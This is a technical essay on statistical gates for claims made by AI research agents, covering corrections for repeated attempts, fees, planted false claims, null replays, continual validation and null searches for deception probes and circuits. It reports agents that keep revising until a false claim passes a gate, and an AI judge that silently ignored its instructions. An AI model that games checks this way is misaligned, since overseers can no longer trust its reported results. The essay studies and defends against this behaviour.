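Even with the best feedback, only 17% of the tested revisions passed on new data after passing all five checks and a correction for every candidate tried. The correction accounts for the number of candidates but not for what the agent learned from repeated results on the same search data. Small holdout samples also explain part of the failure rate. Among claims that had passed on their first attempt, only 25% passed all five checks again on holdout data, and many of the rest failed because the sample was too small. A gatekeeper should therefore compare the 17% pass rate for revisions with 25%, not 100%.

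Knowing which checks had failed helped the agent make real repairs. One rejected claim was that older people have larger ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. The scans had been processed with several versions of the software that measures brain volume, and the version used was linked to the patient's age. The agent added the software version to the analysis, and the revised claim passed on both the search data and the holdout. The feedback came entirely from the search data, so it revealed nothing about the holdout.

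Wei and colleagues allowed up to ten rounds of revision for the flawed claims, with ten candidates per round, and none of the 10,716 candidates that ran passed even provisionally. But they had designed these claims to break rules that the gate enforces, so the result doesn't show whether the gate would reject a false claim with a flaw it doesn't check for.

### Making false claims unprofitable

The gatekeeper can also discourage people from submitting false claims. If a false claim passes with probability a, and passing is worth G to its author, each attempt earns a × G on average. An author who knows the claim is false has no reason to try if an attempt costs more than that.

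Tetenov (2016) argues in *An economic theory of statistical testing* that regulators can screen out bad proposals by setting the test's significance level to the cost of a trial divided by the benefit of approval. Because late-stage drug trials are expensive, he puts the level for an average one at about 15%, which is more lenient than the usual 5%.

Whether a fixed 5% significance level deters false claims depends on how much approval is worth. Bates and colleagues imagine a company that knows its drug is useless and can run a trial for $10 million with a 5% chance of approval. If approval is worth $100 million, the company loses $5 million on average by running the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it gains $40 million on average. If companies then test 20 useless drugs for every effective one, and the test has 80% power, 56% of approved drugs would be useless. *Hypothesis testing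 with e-values* (2024) also criticizes ordinary testing for not discouraging people who already know their claim is false.

Accepting the best of several attempts can make it profitable to test a drug that doesn't work. Bates and colleagues compare two simplified rules for a drug worth $10 billion, with two trials costing $50 million in total. On average, the maker of a placebo loses $44 million if both trials must succeed but gains $444 million if one success is enough.

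An attempt by an AI agent may cost no more than the $1.68 that Miao and colleagues paid per run. If a pass were worth $1,000, Tetenov's rule would then require a significance level of 0.17%, which means a bar of 66 for the deception probe. The gatekeeper could instead keep the level at 5% and charge more than $50 per attempt. If feedback raised a false claim's chance of passing to 13% by the fifth attempt, as in the earlier example, the fee for that attempt would have to exceed $130. The gatekeeper could also replace the fee with a limited allowance of computing time or a waiting period after each rejection.

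Fees work only on authors who know or suspect that their claim is false. Someone who believes a false claim will pay, and an honest author with little money may stay away. Fees are also impractical when a pass is very valuable. If releasing a model were worth $1 billion, and the gate would pass an unsafe model 5% of the time, an attempt would have to cost more than $50 million to deter unsafe submissions, and it would be easier to make the test stricter.

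Rewards can also depend on the strength of the evidence. Bates and colleagues prove that false claims are never profitable on average if and only if the reward is at most the cost of entry multiplied by an e-value. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the result to evidence that accumulates until the author chooses to stop. In one version, the author earns a payment each time the evidence first reaches a set level. False claims remain unprofitable if the payments, each divided by its level, add up to no more than the cost of entry. With an entry cost of $10,000, a gatekeeper could grant limited access worth $100,000 when the evidence reaches 20, and wider access worth another $500,000 when it reaches 100.

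Charging for attempts can partly replace correcting for them. In *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus find that a correction is appropriate to the extent that research costs stay fixed as the number of hypotheses grows. If costs rise in proportion to the number of hypotheses, no correction is needed in their model. An AI agent that already has the data can test another hypothesis at almost no cost, so a gate that charges no fee needs nearly the full correction.

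All of these methods are harder to apply when the gatekeeper can't see the attempts, as with a journal that receives only the finished paper. McCloskey and Michaillat (2024), in *Critical Values Robust to P-hacking*, calculate how strict the threshold must be if researchers keep trying until they succeed or have to stop. Correcting only for the usual number of attempts would be too lenient, because researchers will try more often when the threshold is stricter. Using figures from medical research, they recommend testing at one fifth of the intended significance level, or 1% instead of 5%. Their earlier version, *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values* (2020), raises the critical value for a one-sided test from 1.65 to 2.31 standard errors.

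The figure of one fifth reflects how often human researchers run out of time, money or access to data. If γ is the chance of completing each attempt before having to stop, the corrected level is

α(1 − γ) / (1 − αγ).

At γ = 80%, an intended level of 5% becomes about 1%. At γ = 99%, which may be closer to an AI agent's situation, it becomes 0.05%, and the agent would make about 95 attempts on average for each false claim. As γ approaches 100%, the required level falls to zero and no result is strong enough to pass. A gatekeeper who cannot count an agent's attempts must therefore limit them in some other way or test the final claim on data the agent has never used.

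## Measuring whether the gate works

A gate's stated error rate applies to a single attempt and depends on assumptions that may not hold. The gatekeeper can measure the real rate by submitting claims it knows to be false, letting their authors revise them as usual, and counting how many eventually pass.

### Planted false claims

The gatekeeper could plant a false claim at the gate for deception probes by submitting a probe trained on transcripts with shuffled labels, or one that only detects long transcripts, with a test set in which the deceptive transcripts are longer. The claim should arrive through the usual channel so that reviewers treat it like any other. An author or agent then revises it in response to the usual feedback until the claim passes or the attempts run out. Revision could make the claim true, so someone has to check that the final version is still false before counting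 a pass as a false acceptance.

If a gate accepts 5% of false claims, the chance that it rejects all n planted false claims is 0.95^n. That chance falls below 5% at n = 59, so if the gate accepts none of 59 planted claims, we can say with 95% confidence that its false acceptance rate is below 5%. Each claim counts once, however many times its author revised it, so the result limits the cumulative rate over all attempts, not just the rate for first attempts. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 planted claims with no acceptances, the same number as in the earlier test of a system's failure rate.

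A good gate can easily fail the smallest version of this test, so a larger version that allows one or two acceptances is often better.

| Acceptances tolerated | Planted claims needed to show a rate below 5% | Chance that a gate with a true rate of 1% succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

The gatekeeper must choose a row before starting the test. Someone who plans to test 59 claims, sees one pass and extends the test to 93 is practising optional stopping.

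The planted claims must also be independent of one another. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, Wang and Qi (2026) measured an AI judge that wrongly approved 4 of 42 failed runs by a customer-service agent, all four on the same task. Counting runs puts the upper limit on the judge's false acceptance rate at 20%, but counting tasks puts it near 37%. Fifty-nine rewordings of one false claim would therefore show very little about how often a gate accepts other false claims. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) reports a planted-defect result in AI code review that had a p-value of 0.019 when its 24 observations were treated as independent. The result was no longer statistically significant after a correction for clustering.

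Planted errors need checking too, because a reviewer who passes one that isn't really an error has done nothing wrong. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), the researchers examined 40 of the errors they had inserted into scientific papers and judged 33 to be valid errors, 5 ambiguous and 2 not errors.

Errors that are easy to plant may also be easy to find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) discarded a first set of planted errors because AI reviewers caught almost all of them. He then put 100 subtler errors into ten psychology papers, partly by deleting information. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that none of them found were all omissions. For example, Litvak removed one paper's preregistration details and its statement that the authors had reported every measure and exclusion, and no reviewer asked about either.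 The report on the deception probe has the same kind of flaw because it leaves out five failed attempts. A set of planted claims should therefore include some that are false or misleading only because of what the author left out.

No set of test claims covers every flaw. CONFIRM rejected 150 flawed claims, which puts an upper bound of about 2% on its false acceptance rate, but only for the kinds of flaws in those claims.

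A high rejection rate can also come from a broken gate. *GateTruth* (2026) planted faults in chip designs to see whether benchmark tests would catch them. An outside reviewer found that the software never checked whether the original, correct designs passed. If the hidden tests had been missing, every design would have failed and the software would have reported a perfect detection rate. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes an agent that used up all its attempts because the program it called returned empty output, and the log did not record the empty output. The gatekeeper should submit some sound claims alongside the false ones, and should record crashes and empty files separately from rejections.

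Wang and Qi found a fault that is harder to notice, in which an AI judge ignored part of its instructions without reporting an error. Their company used the judge to score how varied a set of training data was, and told it to penalise sets dominated by a few tasks. It ignored this imbalance in 9 of 37 configurations. In the deployed setting, it returned exactly 0.250 in all 40 runs, however lopsided the data. Replacing the vague instruction with a numerical limit fixed the judge they tested. Wang and Qi recommend removing the property a gate is supposed to judge from its input and checking that the score changes. For a reviewer of probe claims, this could mean removing the control experiments from a report.

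### AI reviewers on papers with planted errors

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 AI reviewers on 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints. The researchers inserted 357 errors in citations, mathematics, numbers and general consistency, ranging from subtle to blatant, and spread each paper's errors over three copies. Every reviewer also read a clean copy. The table gives the results for three of the reviewers. Skepthical is the researchers' own system, which retrieves cited papers and checks calculations with code.

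| Reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning | False flags, astrophysics | False flags, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.5 with a one-sentence prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% | 8.7% | 9.2% |

The last two columns give the share of flags on clean copies that were clearly wrong, not the share of clean papers a gate would reject. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 clean astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and only about three of the 106 were clearly wrong. A gate that rejected every flagged paper would probably have rejected almost all of these "clean" papers, often for real mistakes by their authors. The gatekeeper therefore needs a rule for which flags matter and should measure that rule's error rate.

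Reviewers' performance varies widely by type of error, so overall scores aren't enough. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 47% of the citation errors, and no other reviewer found more than 27%. Claude Code had access to the cited papers but never opened one. Mathematical objections were the least reliable. On clean papers, 30% of them were clearly wrong in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. The choice of model mattered most, with three leading models differing by about 50 percentage points on the same one-sentence prompt. A gatekeeper who changes a reviewer's model therefore has to measure that reviewer again.

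AI models also decided which errors each reviewer had found, and a person checked those decisions for only one paper. Authors could not revise after a rejection in either this benchmark or Litvak's, so the results apply only to first attempts.

### Null replay

When the researcher is an AI agent, the operator can measure the error rate of the whole search more directly. In a *null replay*, the agent receives data that contain no effect and runs its full search, including every revision and resubmission. The operator repeats this many times, using new data and a fresh copy of the agent for each replay. The share of replays that end in an accepted claim estimates the cumulative false acceptance rate for that agent at that gate.

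For the deception probe, the operator could shuffle the labels on the transcripts, give the agent its usual six attempts, and repeat this for 200 runs. If 20 runs ended in an accepted probe, the estimated false acceptance rate would be 10%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 15%. At the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid, the test would cost $336.

Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, used a simple version on 11 datasets. For each dataset, an agent answered a yes-or-no question on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). They ran it 100 times on the real data and 100 times with every column shuffled, varying incidental details such as column names. They counted a "yes" as well supported only if the average answer on the real data was reliably above 50 and the two sets of answers overlapped little. Five datasets met both conditions,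 five met neither, and one met only the first. A single run might still have produced a "yes" on any of the six that failed.

If a gate compares two systems, the simplest null test is to compare a system with itself. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) compared pairs of runs of the same undefended agents. The difference was significant at the 5% level in 3 of 52 pairs, close to the 2.6 expected by chance, although the pairs were not independent because many shared a run.

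The result depends on what the null data preserve. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), on claims about how models explain themselves, puts shuffled labels through the same fitting and intervention steps as the real ones, so any remaining effect must come from the procedure. But shuffling removes misleading signals along with real ones. If deceptive transcripts are longer than honest ones, a probe that relies on length will fail on shuffled labels just as a good probe would. The replay then measures only how often the agent passes by chance. To measure misinterpretation as well, the operator needs data in which the length difference remains but deception is absent. Kamitani and Shirakawa similarly note that a null built inside a research pipeline can share the pipeline's leaks and selection rules, and so miss some of the inflation.

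### Continual validation

A null replay tests only one version of an agent, but operators keep changing prompts, tools and models. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) cites a test in which replacing one Claude model with another raised an agent's false positive rate from 8% to 78%. The paper also shows why three common safeguards fail.

Testing each tool separately is not enough, because an agent can combine tools. In one example, two tests each have an error rate near 5%, but using the second whenever the first finds nothing gives a combined error rate of 5.87%. In the worst case, the combined error rate is the sum of the individual tools' rates.

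Checking every update at a fixed confidence level fails because the risk of passing a bad update accumulates over checks, as it does over independent attempts at any gate. Even if each check has only a 0.5% chance of passing a bad update, a developer who proposes only bad updates will probably get one through within 139 attempts.

Reusing one benchmark fails because an agent can fit itself to the stored cases. In the extreme, a new version of the agent could copy the decisions of a sound analysis on every stored dataset and declare a discovery on every other dataset. It would pass the benchmark but have an error rate of 100% on new data.

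Their alternative, *continual validation*, treats each update as a claim that the new version's error rate is low enough. With a 5% target, it works as follows.

1. The validator freezes the new version, so that nobody can adjust it to the test data.
2. It simulates new datasets under many conditions, in all of which the correct answer is "no effect".
3. It runs the new version and a trusted reference analysis on the same datasets.
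4. It calculates an upper confidence limit on the new version's error rate in each condition.
5. It deploys the version only if every limit is at or below 4.52%. Otherwise the old version stays in use.
6. It tells the developer the decision, and the next update faces a stricter confidence level.

The confidence levels follow the shrinking schedule described earlier, with a total budget of 0.5% for the probability of ever deploying a version whose error rate is above 4.52%. Together, these two limits keep the error rate of each later decision at or below 5%, however many updates the developer proposes. The validator does not need to divide the budget among the conditions, because a version must pass in all of them.

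Sun and colleagues tried this on two AI analysts. One decided whether a test drug delivers its active substance to the body like a reference drug, and the other decided whether to launch a new feature in a shopping app. Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as the developer, proposing one update in each of ten rounds to make the analyst more powerful. The researchers ran every method 20 times, then measured the true error rates on separate simulations.

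| Rule for deploying updates | Drug analyst: runs that ever exceeded 5% | Product analyst: runs that ever exceeded 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy everything | 100% | 60% |
| Deploy if power improves | 100% | 95% |
| Test on one fixed benchmark | 20% | 0% |
| Choose only from options tested at the start | 0% | 0% |
| Continual validation | 0% | 0% |

Without validation, error rates reached 9.8% for the drug analyst and 18.3% for the product analyst. Continual validation held them to at most 4.5% and 4.4%, respectively. The analysts also kept 82% and 96% of the power they would have had if the developer had known every version's true error rate and deployed only valid improvements. Choosing from options fixed at the start was just as safe but kept only 52% and 80% of that power, because it excluded new decision rules. The fixed benchmark kept 98% for the product analyst and did no harm there,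 because its stored cases happened to cover every bad update.

In one run the developer proposed checking the product data every day, which raised the error rate to 17%. The validator rejected the update. The developer then wrote a rule that allowed an early launch only for very small p-values and tightened the final test to compensate.

The method needs many simulations, but fewer when the new version rarely departs from the reference. If the reference has an error rate of 4% and the new version never adds a positive result, the first update needs 1,414 datasets per condition, compared with 28,008 without the reference. In both examples, fixed code made the final decision, so the validator could test the rules without calling a language model. If each simulation had to run a full agent at $1.68, validation would cost about $2,400 per condition with the reference and $47,000 without it.

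The main limit is that someone has to be able to simulate the null. This is fairly easy for a drug study, where the validator can resample real patients and set the difference between the drugs. For a safety claim, the null is an unsafe system, which nobody can create by rearranging existing data. The agent must also be unable to tell simulated data from real data. The guarantee covers only the simulated conditions. The drug analyst's versions stayed within 5% in at least 666 of 690 other conditions and reached 5.8% at worst, when patients' responses affected whether they dropped out.

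### Replay without a simulated null

Gunsilius and colleagues avoid simulating the null by replaying the agent on random parts of the real data. After the agent has chosen an analysis, they run its code on many subsamples and divide these into two groups, according to whether the p-value is at least as small as the original one. They then give a fresh copy of the agent subsamples from each group and count how often it chooses the same analysis. If p is the original p-value, f the share that choose it when it looks favourable and g the share when it does not,

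corrected p = p × f / (p × f + (1 − p) × g).

An agent that ignores the results has f = g, so its p-value does not change. In the earlier immigration example, f was 79 in 500 and g was 32 in 500, which raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030.

The correction cut GPT-6-Luna's rate of significant findings from 98% to 5.1% in the simulated trials described earlier, and from 97% to 5.9% on the altered data from real studies. It also reduces statistical power. An effect that a test planned in advance would detect 79% of the time remained significant after the correction only 50% of the time. For a larger effect, the rates were 99% and 88%.

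The method assumes that the agent chooses in much the same way on small samples as on the full data, and that nobody changed the prompt after seeing results. The agent must also return to the same analysis reasonably often. In 19 of the 99 simulated trials, none of the 640 replays returned to it, so the correction gave no estimate. Small setup mistakes can also distort the replays. In early trials, agents noticed that the data description gave the wrong sample size and spent time trying to explain the difference.

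### Warning signs in the gate's records

A gatekeeper can look for trouble in ordinary submissions without planting anything, for example by checking whether the acceptance rate rises with the attempt number. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, of which 100 are true, the rate falls from 12.5% on first attempts to 6.7% on second attempts and 5.4% on third attempts, because most true claims pass early. If later attempts pass more often than first ones, authors are either repairing their claims or learning how to satisfy the gate.

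Fresh data can distinguish these explanations. Suppose the gatekeeper retests 100 accepted claims with a test that passes 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones. If 50 pass, then about (0.50 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 60%, of the 100 claims are true. Retesting early and late acceptances separately shows whether the late ones are worse. Some failures are not alarming in themselves, since the test fails one in five true claims.

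Disagreement between reviewers can show which accepted claims to recheck first. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts examined 100 claims that an AI verifier had accepted, without being told its verdicts. They found errors in 27.3% of the claims that a second AI judge had disputed and in 2.2% of the randomly chosen ones. They found only five errors in all, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

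Another sign is a rejection that turns into an acceptance when only the wording has changed. If the gate stores hashes of the data and code, software can list every such case. A few of these acceptances are legitimate, because the first version may have been unclear. To measure the effect of wording, the gatekeeper can use the design of *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), which showed AI verifiers the same false answer twice, changing only the wording of a tool's output. Following Dong's repeated readings, the gatekeeper can add a third group in which nothing changes, to show how often the verdict flips by chance.

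### False rejections and the balance between errors

A gate that rejects everything never accepts a false claim, so the gatekeeper must also measure how often the gate rejects true ones. Well-replicated findings can serve as test claims, but building a known effect into the data is safer, as Gunsilius and colleagues did to measure power. The agent should get its usual number of attempts in this test too.

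In *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, Akhtyamov (2026) measured how often a gate for changes to a simulated credit-screening system admitted harmful changes and blocked good ones. The gate admitted 144 of 7,449 proposed changes, and none increased errors on held-out history. Without the gate, the same search admitted 309 harmful changes. But when the rules had changed most drastically, the gate blocked the correct repair in half the runs because its fixed limit on new errors was too strict. When its test cases still had labels from the old rules, it rejected every proposal.

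A single accuracy score can hide which kind of error a gate makes. Wang and Qi compared two checkers that agreed about equally well with a trusted reference. The AI judge accepted 10% of failed runs and rejected 21% of successful ones, while a check of the agent's actions accepted 21% and rejected 12%. The sample was too small to establish the difference, but the two checkers would suit different purposes. *FactReview* (2026) shows the same trade-off within one system for checking claims in papers. Switching from its moderate setting to its lenient one raised coverage from 77.6% to 84.7%, leaving fewer claims unverified, but also raised the rate at which it wrongly marked claims as supported from 6.8% to 10.4%.

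To choose between two settings, the gatekeeper can compare the number of false acceptances the stricter one prevents with the number of false rejections it causes. Raising the bar for the deception probe from 59 to 63 lowers the power for a 65% accurate probe from 91% to 70%, as calculated earlier, but also lowers the per-attempt false acceptance rate from 4.4% to 0.6%. If 900 of 1,000 submitted claims are false, the stricter bar prevents about 34 false acceptances and causes 21 false rejections, so it is worth using if a false acceptance is more than about 0.6 times as bad as a false rejection. If only 500 are false, it prevents 19 false acceptances and causes 105 false rejections, so a false acceptance would have to be more than about 5.5 times as bad.

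The harm from a false rejection also depends on whether the author can try again. If the author can gather more data and resubmit, the rejection may delay the finding by a week. If the gate allows only one attempt, a true finding may be lost, and a team may go on using a worse method.

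## A gate for interpretability claims

An analyst studying a language model's internals can choose among many layers, token positions, prompts, success metrics and ways of switching off parts of the model. Researchers have few agreed standards for these choices, and several explanations often fit the same behaviour equally well. Searching through these options can therefore lead to an accepted false claim even if every analysis was competent.

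In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on one small open model. They put the same factual statements into the model's replies, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to deceive, and trained each probe to tell the two apart. The wording of the instructions explained 71% of the variation in the probes' performance, and the layer explained 3%. The agent that moved its probe from layer to layer therefore picked one of the weaker ways to search. Rewording the instructions would probably have given it a much wider spread of scores.

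Natarajan and colleagues measured performance as the chance that a probe scores a random deceptive reply above a random honest one, which is 50% for a useless probe. The probe with the standard instructions averaged 69% over ten test sets. The best single probe, chosen on separate examples, averaged 72%. Choosing the best specialised probe for each test set after seeing the results gave an average of 80%. Part of that larger gain is probably real, since tests on synthetic data suggest that probes matched to a known type of deception do better. But the best of about twenty probes will usually beat the standard one by luck alone, so an improvement on all ten test sets is weak evidence.

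### Convincing findings in untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found regions of its brain that appeared to respond. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar results in AI. In one experiment, the weights of BERT, an older language model, were replaced with random ones, removing everything it had learned. When the network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its activity still correlated significantly with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted whether it was positive better than chance.

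A correction for multiple tests would remove those correlations. The harder cases are probes that beat chance by a wide margin but do no better on a trained network than on a random one. The paper tested sentiment probes on every layer of the real BERT and on 100 copies with random weights, using 1,000 sentences. The probes on the real model clearly beat chance at every layer, but none was statistically distinguishable from the probes on the random copies. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, only those on the middle layers beat the probes on the random copies.

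Random networks can pass such tests because their layers preserve much of the information in the input. In Pythia-160m, another small model, the word embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) already explain about 45% of the variation in where named places are on the map. A probe could still explain 38% after the embeddings had passed through layers with random weights. Trained layers did better, and the difference was highly significant by the end of the network, so training had added something. But anyone who compared the probe only with guessing would have credited the layers with information that was already in the embeddings.

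### Different analyses, different circuits

A *circuit* is a set of network components, and connections between them, that reproduces a behaviour. Researchers test a circuit by *ablating* the rest of the network, for example by replacing its activity with zeros or with values from another input, and checking whether the behaviour remains.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example of how this can mislead. Two components, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if either component does. A reproduces the behaviour when B is switched off, and B reproduces it when A is switched off, so "only A matters" and "only B matters" both pass the test. A researcher can expose the error by setting A to 1 when the input is 0. The network then outputs 1, but it would output 0 if only B mattered. Setting B to 1 instead refutes the other claim in the same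 way, which leaves only the correct account, that both components matter.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much conclusions about a real model depend on the analyst's choices. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, can complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. Mahale ran 15,840 preregistered combinations of settings for finding the circuit behind this ability, all taken from published software, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. Fixed code then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers matter most and how many components are involved.

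| Analyses compared | Pairs that gave different statements |
|---|---|
| All settings free to vary | 73% |
| Same measure of success | 59% |
| Circuits of equal size, statement names only the layers | 27% |
| Random circuits of equal size, statement names only the layers | 38% |

The last two rows show that the circuits carry some information, though not much. Of the circuits, 48% pointed to early layers and 44% to late ones. An agent that wanted to report late layers and picked settings at random would have an 82% chance of finding a suitable circuit within three successful runs. The 73% figure depends partly on which combinations produced a circuit. More than half produced none, and one measure of success accounted for 52% of those that did. Mahale also tested only one small model on one task.

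Even with fixed settings, the circuit can depend on which examples the analyst used. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated circuit searches on 100 random resamples of the same data, for three models and three tasks. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 0.56 across resamples. Rewording the prompts had less effect, with an overlap of 0.80.

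On a task where the model has to name a year later than a given one, seven different search settings produced circuits whose overlap with the typical circuit ranged from 1 down to 0.09. Six of the seven circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs, so a gate that checked only how well each circuit reproduces the model could not have distinguished those six.

These differences may matter less than they seem. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models that were copying sequences of words, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits differed, and those found with common words looked specialised for common words. But connections found with only one group of words improved performance on the other groups 81% to 97% as much as on their own group. In every model except the smallest,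 the connections shared by most groups gave at least 99% of a full circuit's performance.

The same tests did detect a difference in small networks trained to use two separate rules, so the method can find separate mechanisms when they exist. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that a search picks one of many interchangeable circuits. They could not rule out very small differences or specialisation at particular token positions.

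Mahale considered and rejected this explanation for GPT-2, because any two circuits agreed on which examples they got right hardly more than chance would predict. But the evidence for separate mechanisms is limited, because many of Mahale's circuits were very small and got only about half the examples right, and the larger ones made few errors to compare. The two studies also differ in that Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the input and kept the search method fixed, whereas Mahale mostly changed the method.

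When a claim is about what a circuit does, a gatekeeper can accept different circuits as support for it if each works on the others' inputs. If a claim names particular components, those components should be stable. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring an average overlap above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. Mahale proposes that the analyst list every defensible analysis and file a claim only if, for example, 80% of them agree. For GPT-2, 41% of the analyses agreed on the most common statement.

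### The gate in order

1. The submitter states the claim as a prediction about an intervention, including the size of the effect. "Layer 20 represents deception" might become "Adding the probe's direction to the activity at layer 20 raises the share of false answers by at least 10 percentage points more than adding a random direction of the same length."
2. The gatekeeper locks the search space, which covers every layer, token position, prompt, measure of success and ablation method that the search may use, and the rule for choosing a winner.
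3. The gatekeeper runs the same search on data with shuffled labels and on copies of the model with random weights.
4. The gatekeeper compares the best real result with the best result from each of these null searches.
5. If the claim is still standing, the gatekeeper tests the winning version alone on unseen prompts, carries out the predicted intervention, and repeats the search on a second model.
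6. Any change to the claim, the search or the data after a failure counts as a new attempt. Each attempt gets a share of the error budget, and the submitter has a fixed number of attempts.

An intervention can show that the model uses a signal, which a probe's accuracy can't show. But the analyst can search through interventions too, and sufficiently flexible methods can find a causal explanation even for a random network, so the locked plan should specify the intervention's settings. A developer who only wants an alarm for lies doesn't need to show that the probe's direction causes them. The developer can instead predict how the probe responds to a change in the input, for example that its score rises when a false answer replaces a true one and everything else stays the same.

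The lock must also cover the scoring method. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the same circuit could score up to 85 percentage points higher if the evaluator kept every outgoing connection from the circuit's components instead of only those the search had selected.

The null searches differ from the null replay of an agent described earlier, because ordinary code can repeat a locked search without running the agent again. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a formula for the p-value. Applied to a whole search, it becomes

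p = (1 + null searches whose best result is at least as good as the real one) / (1 + all null searches).

The gatekeeper has to compare the best real probe with the best probe from each null search, because the best of 24 real probes would have an advantage over a typical null probe just from having been selected. The formula is valid for any number of null searches, but the p-value can't fall below 1/(1 + number of null searches), so a 5% threshold needs at least 19. If three attempts split the 5% equally, each needs at least 59.

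Different null searches rule out different explanations.

| Null search | What a claim that beats it has ruled out |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The search got lucky |
| Random weights throughout | Any network of this design would show the same pattern |
| Trained embeddings with random layers above | The pattern was already present in the individual words |

If groups of transcripts come from the same scenario and share a label, the gatekeeper should shuffle labels between whole groups. If a claim about a circuit involves no labels, the gatekeeper can use random circuits of the same size instead of shuffled labels. None of this requires retraining the model, and some null searches need at most one extra pass through it.

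A layer number chosen on one model doesn't carry over to a second, so the gatekeeper repeats the locked procedure for choosing a layer. Natarajan and colleagues repeated their analysis on a model about eight times as large, and the instructions again explained 71% of the variation. If a claim fails on the second model, it may still be true of the first, but the submitter should not present it as true of language models in general.

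### The deception probe at the gate

Suppose the agent searches the 24 combinations of layer, token position and labelling counted earlier. At a 5% threshold, 24 independent probes would give a 71% chance of at least one false acceptance. The true chance is lower because the probes are all tested on the same 100 transcripts, so their scores are correlated. The table shows how the chance depends on that correlation, and what passing score would keep it at 5% for the whole search.

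| Correlation between probes | Chance that a useless probe passes at 5% | Score needed to keep the whole search at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 65 |
| 0.5 | 37% | 64 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 62 |
| 1 | 5% | 59 |

The gatekeeper can set the passing bar without knowing how correlated the probes are. The code repeatedly shuffles the labels, fits all 24 probes, and records the best score, so the recorded scores already reflect the correlation. The bar is the lowest score that at most 5% of these null searches reach. The agent's score of 60 would fail unless the 24 probes were practically identical.

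A correlation of 0.5 nearly halves the false acceptance rate but lowers the bar by only one point. A probe that is right on 65% of transcripts in the long run scores at least 64 about 63% of the time. With 400 transcripts, the equivalent bar would be 228 (57%), and the same probe would almost always reach it. Collecting more transcripts therefore helps a good probe much more than arguing about the correlation.

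In an invented example, suppose that the best of the 24 probes scores 70 and that the agent has three attempts, each tested at a 1.7% threshold. None of 199 searches with shuffled labels reaches 70, so the p-value is 1/200, or 0.5%. But 30 of 99 searches on models with random weights reach 70 or more, which gives a p-value of 31%, so the claim fails. Something in the transcripts lets probes identify the deceptive ones even in an untrained model, and the gatekeeper finds that these are longer.

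For its second attempt, the agent builds a new set of transcripts of equal length. The best score is now 67. Again, none of the 199 shuffled searches reaches it, and only two of the 199 searches on random models do, for a p-value of 1.5%. The claim passes both comparisons. Because it had to pass both, the budget doesn't need to be split between them.

The winning probe is then tested alone on 100 unseen transcripts. Because only one probe is tested, the threshold is 62 correct, which a useless probe reaches about 1% of the time. A probe with a long-run accuracy of 65% has about a 77% chance of passing. The gatekeeper then checks the predicted effect on the model's answers and repeats the search on a second model. The final report should include both attempts, all 24 probes, and the results of the null searches.

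### Screening thousands of features

Some claims are about a long list of features instead of one probe. A *sparse autoencoder* is an additional network that breaks a model's activity into thousands of features, each meant to be active on only a few inputs. Testing 32,000 useless features at a 5% significance level would produce about 1,600 false findings.

*Model-X knockoffs* limit the expected false share of such a list by giving every feature a synthetic competitor. The method works as follows.

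1. Create a copy of each feature, called its knockoff. The knockoffs imitate the correlations among the real features, but the analyst builds them without looking at the labels.
2. Fit one model that predicts the label from the real features and the knockoffs together.
3. For each feature, subtract the size of the knockoff's weight in that model from the size of the real feature's weight.
4. For a given margin, count the features that beat their knockoffs by at least that much, and the knockoffs that beat their features by at least that much.
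5. Find the smallest margin at which (1 + knockoff wins) / feature wins is no more than the target false share, and accept the features that won by at least that margin.

A feature that adds nothing to the prediction is equally likely to score above or below its knockoff. The number of knockoffs that outscore their features by a given margin therefore estimates how many useless features outscore their knockoffs by the same margin.

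Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this method to a small model reading 4,096 sentences from film reviews. He kept the 512 most active of 32,768 features and tested which of them help predict whether a sentence is positive. With a target of 10%, the method accepted 129 features. Under the rule in step 5, at most 11 knockoffs can have won by the same margin.

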